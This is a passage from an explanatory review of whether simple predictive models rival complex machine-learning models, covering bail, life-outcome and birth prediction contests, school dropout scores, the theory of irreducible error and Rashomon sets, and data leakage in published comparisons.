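Police don't catch people at random. Holsinger and colleagues quote Dressel and Farid as saying that black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. A model can raise its measured AUC by learning where police make arrests, and a flexible model with many inputs may do this better than a short rule. So some of the trees' small lead could come from predicting policing better. Wang and colleagues used convictions in Kentucky, which excludes arrests that didn't lead to a conviction but still misses undetected crimes.

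### Bail and the people judges detained

Courts record every missed court date, so failure to appear is measured more reliably than rearrest. But judges hold some defendants in jail until trial, and nobody can observe whether those people would have come to court. Two well-known studies dealt with this problem in different ways.

*Simple rules for complex decisions* (Jung and colleagues, 2017) found that a checklist with two factors, age and previous failures to appear, did better than judges at deciding which defendants to release before trial, and matched a sophisticated statistical model. In the researchers' method, select-regress-and-round, an analyst selects a few predictors, fits a regression and rounds the weights to small whole numbers that an official can add up in their head. To estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, the researchers trained a statistical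 model on the released defendants and applied it to the detained ones. This assumes that the two groups behave alike when their recorded facts are the same. If judges detained people for good reasons that aren't in the records, the estimates are too optimistic, so the researchers also checked how much such reasons could change the results. In 22 other domains, similar checklists rivalled penalised regressions that used far more information.

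Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied boosted trees to New York City cases in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They could compare lenient judges with strict ones because the courts assign cases almost at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers use the trees to select ten of the lenient judges' 90 to detain, which leaves 80 people whose behaviour after release is known. They can then compare these people's missed court dates with those of the 80 released by the strict judges. This method doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, but it can only test decisions to detain more people than the lenient judges did.

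The study's best-known estimates come from a broader simulation that fills in outcomes for detained defendants. In that simulation, the trees could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

These gains are measured against judges, who may be a weak baseline. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which decision trees using only a few facts accurately reproduced British bail decisions. If judges use rules of thumb, a well-made checklist could beat them too, as it did in the study by Jung and colleagues. Neither that study nor Kleinberg's tested the two-factor checklist and the boosted trees on the same defendants, so the New York results don't show how much of the gain required a large model.

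## Can large models predict individual life outcomes better than a few variables?

On survey data, the best models have predicted life outcomes only slightly better than a regression on one to four variables. On national registers covering millions of people, boosted trees clearly beat a six-variable regression, but a transformer and an LLM did no better than the trees.

Much of this research measures accuracy with R², which compares a model's errors with the errors from predicting the average for everyone:

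R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone. Suppose the average school grade is 3.0 and four children get grades of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. Predicting 3.0 for all of them gives squared errors that total 2.5. A model that predicts 2.9, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.1 has squared errors that total 1.94, so its R² is 1 − 1.94/2.5 = 0.22. Its predictions are on the correct side of the average for every child, but they differ by only 0.2 between the weakest and strongest pupils, whose grades differ by 2.0.

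### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study follows children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. In 2017, before the age-15 data became public, the organisers of a contest asked other researchers to predict six outcomes recorded in it: the child's grade point average (GPA) and grit, and whether the household had experienced eviction, material hardship, a layoff or job training. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

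Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, along with the six outcomes for half of the families. The organisers kept the other half to score the entries. Their benchmark was a regression on four variables chosen by an expert. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age 9.

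The best of the 160 teams reached an R² of about 0.2 for GPA and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is about 11% smaller than if you predicted the average for everyone, and at 0.05 it is less than 3% smaller. The benchmark was only slightly worse than the best entry and beat many of the others. On every outcome, even the two most different entries made predictions that were closer to each other than the best entry's predictions were to the truth.

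This is strong evidence that the extra variables and more complex methods added little on these data, because so many teams tried and none could see the outcomes they had to predict. It is weaker evidence that the predictions were useless. R² tends to be low for uncommon yes-or-no outcomes, and only 6% of families in the training data had faced eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*. A model with a low R² can still rank people fairly well. In a Dutch contest on predicting births, a regression with an R² of 0.15 had an AUC of 0.79.

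### One variable and 484 outcomes

The six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models, from penalised regressions to boosted trees and neural networks, and let a program select the best. The benchmark, even simpler than before, was a regression on the single variable with the strongest linear link to the outcome.

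The median R² of the selected models was 0.03, and the median gain over one variable was 0.01. The benchmark did better than the selected model on 31% of the outcomes. The table shows R² for some of the more predictable outcomes.

| Outcome at age 15 | Selected model | One-variable regression |
|---|---|---|
| Child's biological parents are married to each other | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
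| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Caregiver has ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Doctor has diagnosed the child with asthma | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Child has public health insurance | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Child's waist measurement | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Household received food stamps | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Some of these gains are large enough to matter, but adding a second or third variable to the regression might have closed the gap. For height, the single variable was the child's sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added height percentile at age 9, the regression's R² rose from 0.33 to 0.62, the same as the selected model's.

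The benchmark probably won largely because the sample was small. The one-variable regression was among the program's candidates, but with data on only 2,121 families, the program often picked another candidate that did worse on new cases. Cantrell and colleagues also left out tabular foundation models, which do well on small tables, and say it is an open question how those models would perform on this task.

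### Forty families

Salganik says in Princeton University's *The Book of Life* that poor predictions would be acceptable if researchers could explain them. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues looked for explanations in 40 families from the study, which they selected using the Challenge results (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). A 2023 preprint, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, reports 114 interviews with 73 people.

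The researchers looked for two kinds of error. Learning error arises when the data contain the relevant facts but too few similar families for a model to learn what those facts imply. More families would reduce it. The other kind would remain even with unlimited families, because the recorded facts don't determine the outcome. Citing the interview study, Cantrell and colleagues say this can happen over six years because small differences between children grow or important events intervene. For example, a model using data up to age 9 can't account for a parent falling ill when the child is 12.

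Interviews with forty families can show that such events happen, but not how much of the total error they cause. The sample is small, and people who already know an outcome can usually find events that seem to have led to it. Using far more data is a more direct way to test for learning error.

### Predicting births in the Netherlands

The 2024 PreFer contest asked researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. In the first phase, 147 researchers submitted 69 models built on a survey in which 987 people had known outcomes. In the second, 12 teams used government registers of income, jobs, households, addresses and family networks, with about four million people in the training data. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) compares the results with simple regressions.

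The contest's measure was F1, which combines the share of births a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right:

F1 = 2 × correct positive predictions / (all positive predictions + all people who had a child)

| Data | Model | Births found | Positive predictions that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Boosted trees (winner) | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |
| Survey | Regression on stated intentions | 55% | 76% | 0.64 |
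| Survey | Demographic regression | 18% | 39% | 0.25 |
| Registers | Boosted trees (winner) | 64% | 55% | 0.59 |
| Registers | Demographic regression | 12% | 49% | 0.19 |

The intentions regression uses one variable, which records whether and how soon people hope to have a child. Only 38% of the survey models beat it. The test group had 395 people, of whom about 88 had a child. The winner found about 58 of them with six false alarms, while the intentions regression found about 48 with 15. The improvement is real but modest for a model with 86 variables, and its size is uncertain because the test group was small. Without the questions on intentions, the winner's F1 fell to 0.65.

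On the registers, which don't record intentions, the trees' F1 was three times that of the demographic regression. This overstates their lead because the regression used a fixed cut-off of 50%, as TabPFN did on the slow-breathing task, while several teams tuned theirs. Under the bell-curve assumption from the loan example, the regression's AUC of 0.79 implies an F1 of about 0.45 at the best cut-off. The trees' 0.59 is still too far ahead to call a match. The regression had only six variables, including age, education and the age of the youngest child, so one with more variables might have come closer.

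The register model improved little after its first 100,000 training cases. When Sivak and colleagues tested both winning models on the same people, the one built on the small survey had lower error. This suggests that asking people about their plans helped prediction more than adding millions of records.

Some births also depend on chance. The researchers simulated couples for whom miscarriage, contraceptive failure and the month of conception depend partly on chance, and estimated that even a model with perfect data on people's intentions would reach an F1 of only 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey. That ceiling is well above 0.76, so such chance events explain only part of the shortfall. The true ceiling is probably lower, because the simulated couples never change their minds or separate.

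### How much of life2vec's gain survives?

*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) describes life2vec, the best-known large model of this kind. It treats a life as a text in which each diagnosis, job or change of income is a word. Its transformer trains in the same way as Revolut's PRAGMA, but on Danish registers covering about six million people, and then learns a specific task. The main task was to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years of the start of 2016. Life2vec scored about 11% higher than the life tables, logistic regression and simpler neural networks it was compared with.

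PreFer was a harder test because its entries included well-built boosted trees. One team entered a transformer that Sivak and colleagues list as a fine-tuned life2vec, and another fine-tuned an LLM on register data rewritten as text. Both scored slightly below the trees, with an F1 of 0.57 against 0.59. The test group had more than a million people, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The winning trees ran on default settings, while the LLM team used about 1,200 hours on a supercomputer's GPU nodes.

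This leaves the Danish result unsettled, because the Dutch contestants had no medical records, and long sequences of diagnoses may predict death better than sequences of jobs and addresses predict births. But a stronger competitor could only shrink the 11% lead. The LLM result is also dated, because the team used a 2024 model with eight billion parameters and had to cut its data to fit the available computing time.

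### Scoring pupils in Wisconsin

A school may need something other than the most accurate forecast. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system combined random forests, boosted trees and other models to estimate each younger pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 facts, such as test scores, family income and school size, and labelled about 11% of pupils high risk.

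*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 pupils and found that risk scores ranked them fairly well by their likelihood of graduating on time, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

They then trained two new boosted-tree models. The first used facts about both the pupils and their surroundings. The second used only facts about the school and district, so every pupil in the same school and year got roughly the same score. Among the 11% of pupils the first model ranked most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% ranked most at risk by the second. Both models were boosted trees, so the difference in graduation rates reflects the added individual facts rather than any gain from using trees instead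 of a regression.

Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so 11% is about 7,150. The full model's list would contain about 2,790 pupils who won't graduate on time, and the other list about 2,290. Perdomo and colleagues consider this gap irrelevant to the choice of whom to help. They assume that help raises the chance of graduating by the same amount, say five percentage points, for anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate. Helping the pupils on either list would then produce about 360 extra graduates.

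The conclusion depends on that assumption. If help instead worked for one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise fail to graduate, the full list would yield about 350 extra graduates and the school-based list about 290. But pupils on the school-based list had better attendance and test scores, so they might need less help to graduate. The school-based list also misses struggling pupils in good districts. However, it points to remedies for whole schools, such as smaller classes, and five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this makes it a "much more actionable way" to raise graduation rates.

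### Predicting well and helping

A risk score estimates what will happen to a pupil, but a school deciding whom to tutor needs to know how much tutoring would help each one. A pupil with a 40% chance of graduating may have problems that tutoring cannot fix, while one with an 80% chance may need only a few weeks of help with algebra.

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the Wisconsin system helped by comparing pupils just above and below the cut-off for the high-risk label. These pupils had almost identical scores, so any jump in graduation rates at the cut-off should come from the label and whatever schools did in response. The label appeared to raise on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, which is consistent with a large benefit or none. The estimate applies only to pupils near the cut-off and is weak evidence about those at the greatest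 risk.

Better accuracy alone might not have changed this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that schools received no set instructions on how to act on a score, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. The scores also ranked some pupils in the wrong order. White pupils with a score of about 0.35 graduated as often as non-white pupils with a score of about 0.6, so a school working up from the lowest score would have reached the white pupils first.

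Perdomo and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of another early warning system, in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils. After a year, the schools that used it had slightly less chronic absence, but no measurable difference in suspensions or low grades.

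## Why do simple models so often come close?

Simple models often come close because the recorded facts only partly determine the outcome, which limits how far ahead any model can get. The gap can narrow further when inputs overlap, when the data are carefully prepared, or when the population later changes.

### Irreducible error

In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues define irreducible error as the expected error of the best possible rule for a given set of inputs. They point out that 55% accuracy would be a striking success for predicting whether a stock will rise, but extremely weak for predicting the movement of the Earth. Because the error is irreducible only for a given set of inputs, a hospital may lower it by recording something new, such as whether a patient lives alone.

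A model's expected squared error has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the error that no model can remove. Bias is the error from patterns the model can't represent however much data it has, such as a curve fitted with a straight line. Variance is the error from fitting the model to one sample when another would have given different weights. The three add up because the noise in a new case is independent of the training sample. For a regression, the variance is roughly the noise times the number of weights, divided by the number of training cases.

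Suppose the true pattern has a variance of 1. A simple model with five weights misses a tenth of that variance, so its squared bias is 0.1. A flexible model with 200 weights can represent the whole pattern. Both are fitted to 2,000 cases.

| Noise | Highest possible R² | Simple model's error | Flexible model's error | Flexible model's advantage with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.200 | 0.110 | 50% less error |
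| 1 | 0.50 | 1.103 | 1.100 | 9% less error |
| 4 | 0.20 | 4.110 | 4.400 | 2.4% less error |

In the bottom row, the highest possible R² is about what the best entries in the Fragile Families Challenge achieved for school grades. The flexible model does worse there because it fits so much noise. It would need about 7,800 cases (195 extra weights × 4 / 0.1) to match the simple model, and even with unlimited data its error would be at most 2.4% lower. In the top row, the simple model misses the same tenth of the pattern, but that tenth makes up half of its error.

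The surgery benchmark covers five million operations, so variance is negligible and regression's deficit of one to three AUC points is probably almost all due to bias.

### Why the exact weights matter so little

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that a model can predict well, and often better than experts, even if nobody has calculated the best weights for its inputs. He called such models "improper". In the simplest version, an analyst chooses the inputs, decides whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, puts them on a common scale and adds them up with equal weights.

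The reason is that two weighted sums of overlapping inputs are nearly the same sum. Suppose there are d inputs, each with a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of r. One sum uses weights w₁ to w_d, which add up to 1, and the other gives every input a weight of 1/d. The covariance of the two sums is r + (1 − r)/d, which is also the variance of the equal-weight sum. The variance of the other sum is r + (1 − r) × Σwᵢ². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

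correlation = √[(r + (1 − r)/d) / (r + (1 − r) × Σwᵢ²)]

Suppose four inputs have r = 0.3 and best weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The squared weights add up to 0.30, so the correlation between the equal-weight sum and the best sum is √(0.475 / 0.51) = 0.965. The error left by the best weights is uncorrelated with every input, so the equal-weight sum's correlation with the outcome is 0.965 times that of the best sum. If the best weights give an R² of 0.25, equal weights give 0.233. A regression also has to estimate its weights from data, and by the variance formula above, it would need about 130 cases before its three extra weights improved its predictions.

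*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) calls this insensitivity the flat maximum effect. Hand shows that for any weights that aren't negative, the correlation is at least the smallest row average in the table of correlations between the inputs. In the example, that minimum is (1 + 3 × 0.3) / 4 = 0.475, which is much lower than the usual result.

Equal weights work badly when the inputs are uncorrelated and differ greatly in importance. With ten uncorrelated inputs of which only one matters, the correlation between the equally weighted sum and the best-weighted sum is √(0.1 / 1) = 0.32. The argument also applies only to models that are sums of the same inputs, so it helps explain why a points score can match a regression, but not why a regression can match boosted trees. It also doesn't justify leaving out useful inputs, as the short Kentucky score did.

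### Many good models

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models f in a class F whose training error L(f) is within a margin θ of the lowest:

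Rashomon set = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ}

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set.

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely on the home-equity data from the FICO challenge. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that scrambling the outside risk estimate raised the boosted trees' error by 18%, but raised the two-layer additive model's error by only 1%, although that model predicted at least as well. They also found a single tree with seven end points that was right 72% of the time, about the same as the boosted trees.

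The theory that some good models will be simple assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ of it, and that changing a model by δ changes its error by at most Kδ. The simple model near the best model then has an error at most Kδ above the lowest, so it is in the Rashomon set if Kδ ≤ θ. Semenova and colleagues extend this to many simple models. If the set has room for several separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains a simple model, so a larger set contains more of them.

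The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on its assumption that some simple model makes predictions close to the complex model's. If error means the average distance between the predicted probability and the outcome, K is 1. A margin of 0.01 then requires a simple model whose predictions differ from the complex model's by no more than one percentage point on average. Someone who already knew that such a model existed would have little need for the theorem. Rudin and colleagues defend the assumption partly by noting that a single tree can reproduce any collection of boosted trees, but that tree has to be deeper and may be far too deep to read.

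Semenova and colleagues also prove a version of their result that treats the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. A sample of 1,000 has at least a 99% chance of including a good model if 0.46% of the complex models are good (1 − 0.01^(1/1000)). Real Rashomon sets, the sets of good models, make up a much smaller share. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites about 10⁻³⁷% for large ones. Semenova and colleagues call the random sample an artificial example, so these small shares don't refute their theory. But they do mean the case for simple models depends on their being close to good complex models rather than on luck.

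### How noise makes room for simple models

Suppose chance flips each yes-or-no outcome with probability ρ, which is less than one half. A model that was wrong about a share e of the original outcomes is now wrong about this share:

e × (1 − ρ) + (1 − e) × ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × e

With ρ = 0.3, error rates of 5% and 10% become 32% and 34%. The gap between the models shrinks from five points to two, so both now fall within a two-point margin. Noise of this kind shrinks every gap by the same factor, so a model that was already within the margin stays within it.

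*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that noise also leads analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more between samples. For an error rate e, the variance per case is e × (1 − e), which rises from 0.05 to 0.22 when the error rate goes from 5% to 32%. Complex models then do much better on their training data than on new data. When analysts see this gap in tests on held-back cases, they switch to a simpler class of models. A larger share of the models in that class perform nearly as well as the best one in it, which makes it more likely that an even simpler model will do about as well.

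Only parts of this argument have proofs. Semenova and colleagues prove that random flips increase the variance, and that a higher variance loosens a theoretical limit on the gap between training error and true error. They also prove that shallower trees have a higher Rashomon ratio, but only for fully grown trees with yes-or-no inputs. That proof assumes that every end point of a good tree gets clearly more cases right than wrong, and that some inputs are too weak to produce a good tree by themselves. Their theorem linking noise directly to the ratio covers ridge regression with noise in the inputs rather than the outcomes.

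The researchers acknowledge that experiments, rather than a tight set of theorems, support most of the link. As they added noise to four datasets, testing on held-back cases favoured shallower trees. On 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average with noise. The ratio can mislead, because it may rise when an analyst moves to a smaller class of models even if that class contains fewer good ones.

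### The "Occam dilemma"

Breiman believed that accurate models usually had to be complicated, and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the "Occam dilemma". Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the conflict is removed by the Rashomon effect, Breiman's name for the existence of many different models with similar accuracy, because some of those models are likely to be simple. On this view, Breiman saw a trade-off because the simple models of his time were linear regressions and decision trees built one split at a time, without revising earlier splits. Additive models and optimised trees can predict much better and still fit on a page.

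In a published reply to Breiman, Bruce Hoadley, who designed scorecards at Fair Isaac (now FICO), reported that his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights on one dataset. Breiman dismissed the case as an exception, while Rudin considers such results the norm.

Rudin limits the claim to noisy outcomes. Recognising a chair in a photograph isn't noisy, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and very complex networks dominate tasks like this. Rudin writes that such networks haven't made noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". That is too strong as a general rule, since loan defaults are noisy and TabPFN-3 beat regression on every dataset in the 2026 credit benchmark. However, the benchmark didn't compare TabPFN-3 with an additive model of the kind Rudin recommends.

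There may also be many good models but none simple enough to use. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) search for good models across several classes at once, and note that a class may be left out if others outperform it. On the Kentucky data, with a margin of 0.01 AUC, the EBM belongs in the same set as the boosted trees, but the short points score doesn't.

An analyst can't tell from noise alone whether a simple enough model exists, because nobody knows δ in advance. Searching for the simple model is more useful. Heile and colleagues' program finds almost all of the near-best small trees and is orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. An analyst can test the best of these trees against boosted trees to see whether the loss is acceptable.

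### Diminishing returns and a changing population

Hand's explanation begins with what each extra input adds. Suppose every input has a correlation of c with the outcome and r with every other input. The share of the outcome's variance that d inputs explain is then

share explained = d × c² / (1 + (d − 1) × r)

If every input has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and 0.5 with each other input, one input explains 25% of the variance in the outcome, two explain 33%, four explain 40% and 20 explain 48%. The last 16 inputs together add less than the second one did, and no number of inputs could explain more than 50%. In practice the first few inputs usually account for an even larger share of the total, because analysts start with the strongest ones. But if the inputs were uncorrelated with each other, each would add 25 percentage points and four would explain all the variance.

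Hand argues that added complexity in a model also brings diminishing returns, and that changes in the population can erase the small gains. One test used personal loans that a British bank made between 1993 and 1997. Hand built a decision tree and a linear model on 2,500 customers and applied both to later ones. The tree was better at first, but its lead had disappeared by around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so a bank that waited to see which customers repaid would have started using the models at about that point.

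Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, replied that later gains can still matter even if early ones are easier. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, agreed that there had been substantial advances and accepted Friedman's example of reading postcodes, where the population probably changes little. Stine, in *Comment*, was sympathetic to Hand's argument but had expected more examples of complex models failing.

Hand also considers small differences irrelevant when nobody knows how serious each kind of mistake will be. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, describes an important exception. Analysts can compare models under a range of assumptions about how serious the mistakes are, and if one model is better under all of them, this uncertainty is no reason to ignore its lead.

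Later evidence supports only part of Hand's argument. Moving models between Florida and Kentucky reduced their accuracy far more than choosing the EBM over boosted trees did, but the short points score lost about as much accuracy as the trees. In the largest health system that tested eCART, the old regression became less accurate over time, while the new trees did not. Complex models therefore don't always lose their advantage when conditions change, and a single tree trained on 2,500 customers is weak evidence of how modern models will perform over time.

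### Work done on the inputs

People often transform the inputs before training, which lets a simple model fit patterns it would otherwise miss. Suppose a quarter of patients have a temperature of 35°C, half have 37°C and a quarter have 39°C. The risk of deterioration is 2% at 37°C and 10% at the two extremes. A regression on temperature has no upward or downward trend to fit, so its AUC is 0.5. If an analyst replaces temperature with its distance from 37°C, the regression's AUC rises to 0.68. Boosted trees reach 0.68 with either input, because they can split the data both below and above 37°C. The designers of NEWS made a similar transformation by hand when they gave points for readings on both sides of normal.

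Readable models can also help people find mistakes in the data. Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes from dispatchers' notes and cable records going back to the 1880s. Boosted trees did no better than logistic regression, but engineers could read the regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem. According to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on a talk by Rudin, accuracy improved after the team switched to readable models. The team could presumably have given the boosted trees the corrected data too, so this is better evidence for the value of the engineers' corrections than for the accuracy of regression.

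Sometimes researchers can build a simple model by finding out which input a complex one relies on. INFORMS describes an opaque model that predicted breast cancer years ahead from mammograms. Rudin's team discovered that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. They built a much simpler model around that asymmetry, and it performed nearly as well.

This complicates Rudin's explanation of why neural networks dominate image recognition. Image labels have little noise, but images are also raw inputs, with no column recording whether an object has four legs and a seat. A credit file or medical record contains facts that people have already selected as relevant, and some, such as a diagnosis or an outside risk estimate, summarise a great deal of earlier judgement. Comparing photographs with loan files therefore can't separate the effect of noise from the effect of this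 preparation.

### Completeness

Fudenberg and colleagues measure how much of the achievable improvement a model captures, and call this its completeness:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − irreducible error)

One of their examples uses 8,906 answers from 179 students, who stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. Predicting each lottery's average payout gave a squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model with four adjustable numbers, reduced it to 67.38. To estimate the irreducible error, Fudenberg and colleagues predicted the average answer that other students had given to the same lottery, which left an error of 65.58. The theory's completeness is therefore

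(103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43 / 38.23 = 95%

No model with the same inputs could do much better than an error of 67.38, even though that figure looks poor by itself. The older expected utility model captured only 11% of the achievable improvement. For predicting how people make up sequences of coin flips, the best theory tested captured 24% of it. Short formulas can therefore miss most of what is predictable, even about human behaviour.

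A high completeness score is limited evidence for a theory, since a very flexible theory could fit almost any data. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with a measure of how much a theory rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) notes that the original completeness measure considers only a theory's best-fitting version, but a hospital with few patients may end up with weights far from the best ones.

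Estimating the irreducible error directly requires many cases with identical inputs, which is possible with 50 lotteries but not with 69 facts about each surgical patient. The best known model can be used in place of the ideal one, although this overstates completeness if a better model exists. For the Kentucky data, the benchmark is the boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.759. If the error is 1 − AUC and the naive error is 0.5, the boosted trees reduce the error by 0.259. The EBM reduces it by 0.251, so its completeness is 97%, and the short points score reduces it by 0.208, so its completeness is 80%.

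Hand did a similar calculation on ten randomly chosen datasets. A linear model achieved between 85% and 100% of the best published method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. But on one dataset, it achieved 91% of the improvement and still had an error rate of 8.3%, about six times the best method's 1.4%.

### When ties should fail

Completeness also gives a condition for when a flexible model should win. With unlimited data, the simple model's deficit is the share of the achievable improvement that it misses. With limited data, the flexible model also pays for its extra weights. Using squared error, and assuming that the flexible model can represent the whole pattern, it wins by more than a margin m if

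(1 − completeness) × achievable improvement > m + extra weights × noise / cases

In the example with five and 200 weights, the simple model's completeness is 90% and the achievable improvement is 1, so the left side is 0.1. With a margin of 0.05 and noise of 4, the flexible model needs more than 15,600 cases (195 × 4 / 0.05) to beat the simple model by more than the margin. With noise of 0.1, it needs more than 390.

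Simple models should therefore fall behind large ones when the inputs nearly determine the outcome and their effects combine in ways that the simple model leaves out. Plentiful data makes this more likely, as does a population stable enough for finer patterns to last. Laboratory measurements often meet these conditions, which fits the finding that regression does much worse than large models on them in TabArena. Simple models can also fall short of a tie when outcomes are noisy, as with loan defaults, if the margin allowed for a tie is very small.

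## How far can the published comparisons be trusted?

Published comparisons often contain errors. Some make complex models look better than they are. In the clinical review by Christodoulou and colleagues, for example, machine learning performed better only in the comparisons at high risk of bias. Other errors lead researchers to declare a tie that their data can't support.

### Leakage and the civil-war models

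Leakage occurs when a model gets information about the outcome that it won't have in real use. A model that predicts high blood pressure will score very well if its inputs include drugs for high blood pressure, but doctors will learn nothing new from it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers by May 2024. Neither count gives an error rate for science as a whole, because both cover only the literatures that someone checked for leakage.

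Kapoor and Narayanan also checked 12 papers that predict civil wars from facts such as a country's income and form of government. Four of the papers claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, and they found errors only in those four. If any four of the 12 papers had been equally likely to contain the errors, the chance of it being exactly those four would have been one in 495.

An earlier and longer version, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, traces each error. Muchlinski and colleagues had tested a random forest on data in which 95% of the values were missing. They filled the gaps with a program that used both the training data and the outcomes in the test data, so the values it filled in for war years resembled those from earlier wars, and likewise for peace years. Two later papers, by Colaresi and Mahmood and by Yu Wang,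 reused a dataset that the same team had filled in. Kaufman and colleagues made a different mistake by including other researchers' counts of the civil wars in progress among their inputs, which is almost the same information as the outcome they were predicting.

| Paper | Measure | Published: best complex model | Published: best regression | Corrected: best complex model | Corrected: best regression |
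|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUC | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUC | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Yu Wang | AUC | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 97.5% |

The filled-in values helped the forests more than the regressions because of how they were distributed. For agricultural exports as a share of the economy, the values for peace years fell in a narrow band. A forest can learn that a country inside the band is at peace, while a regression can only learn that risk rises or falls as the share increases.

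The corrections remove the evidence that complex models are better at this task, but they don't prove that regression is as good. The corrected test of the first model still uses data in which 95% of the values are guesses, a choice Kapoor and Narayanan say they don't endorse. Civil wars also begin rarely, so there are few cases to test on. One of the other papers tested its model on 11 outbreaks, and its AUC of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

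Leakage can also inflate every model's score equally. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten models to identify which of 442,067 Americans had ever had a heart attack. With all 39 inputs, every model had an AUC of about 0.89. Two inputs, a chest scan and a diagnosis of angina or heart disease, often follow a heart attack. Removing them lowered the AUC of every model, from logistic regression to a tabular foundation model, by about 0.05. Both are yes-or-no inputs, which a regression can use as easily as a forest of decision trees can.

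### Weak baselines and the aftershock network

Kaufman and colleagues compared their models with a rule that always predicts peace, which was right 86.1% of the time. But they were predicting whether a war was under way, and most wars last longer than a year, so repeating last year's outcome is a stronger rule. Kapoor and Narayanan found that it was right 97.5% of the time and that none of the corrected models beat it. The original paper had also set the penalty in its lasso so badly that every weight was zero and the lasso, too, always predicted peace. Its accuracy rose from 86% to 97.5% once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the analysis.

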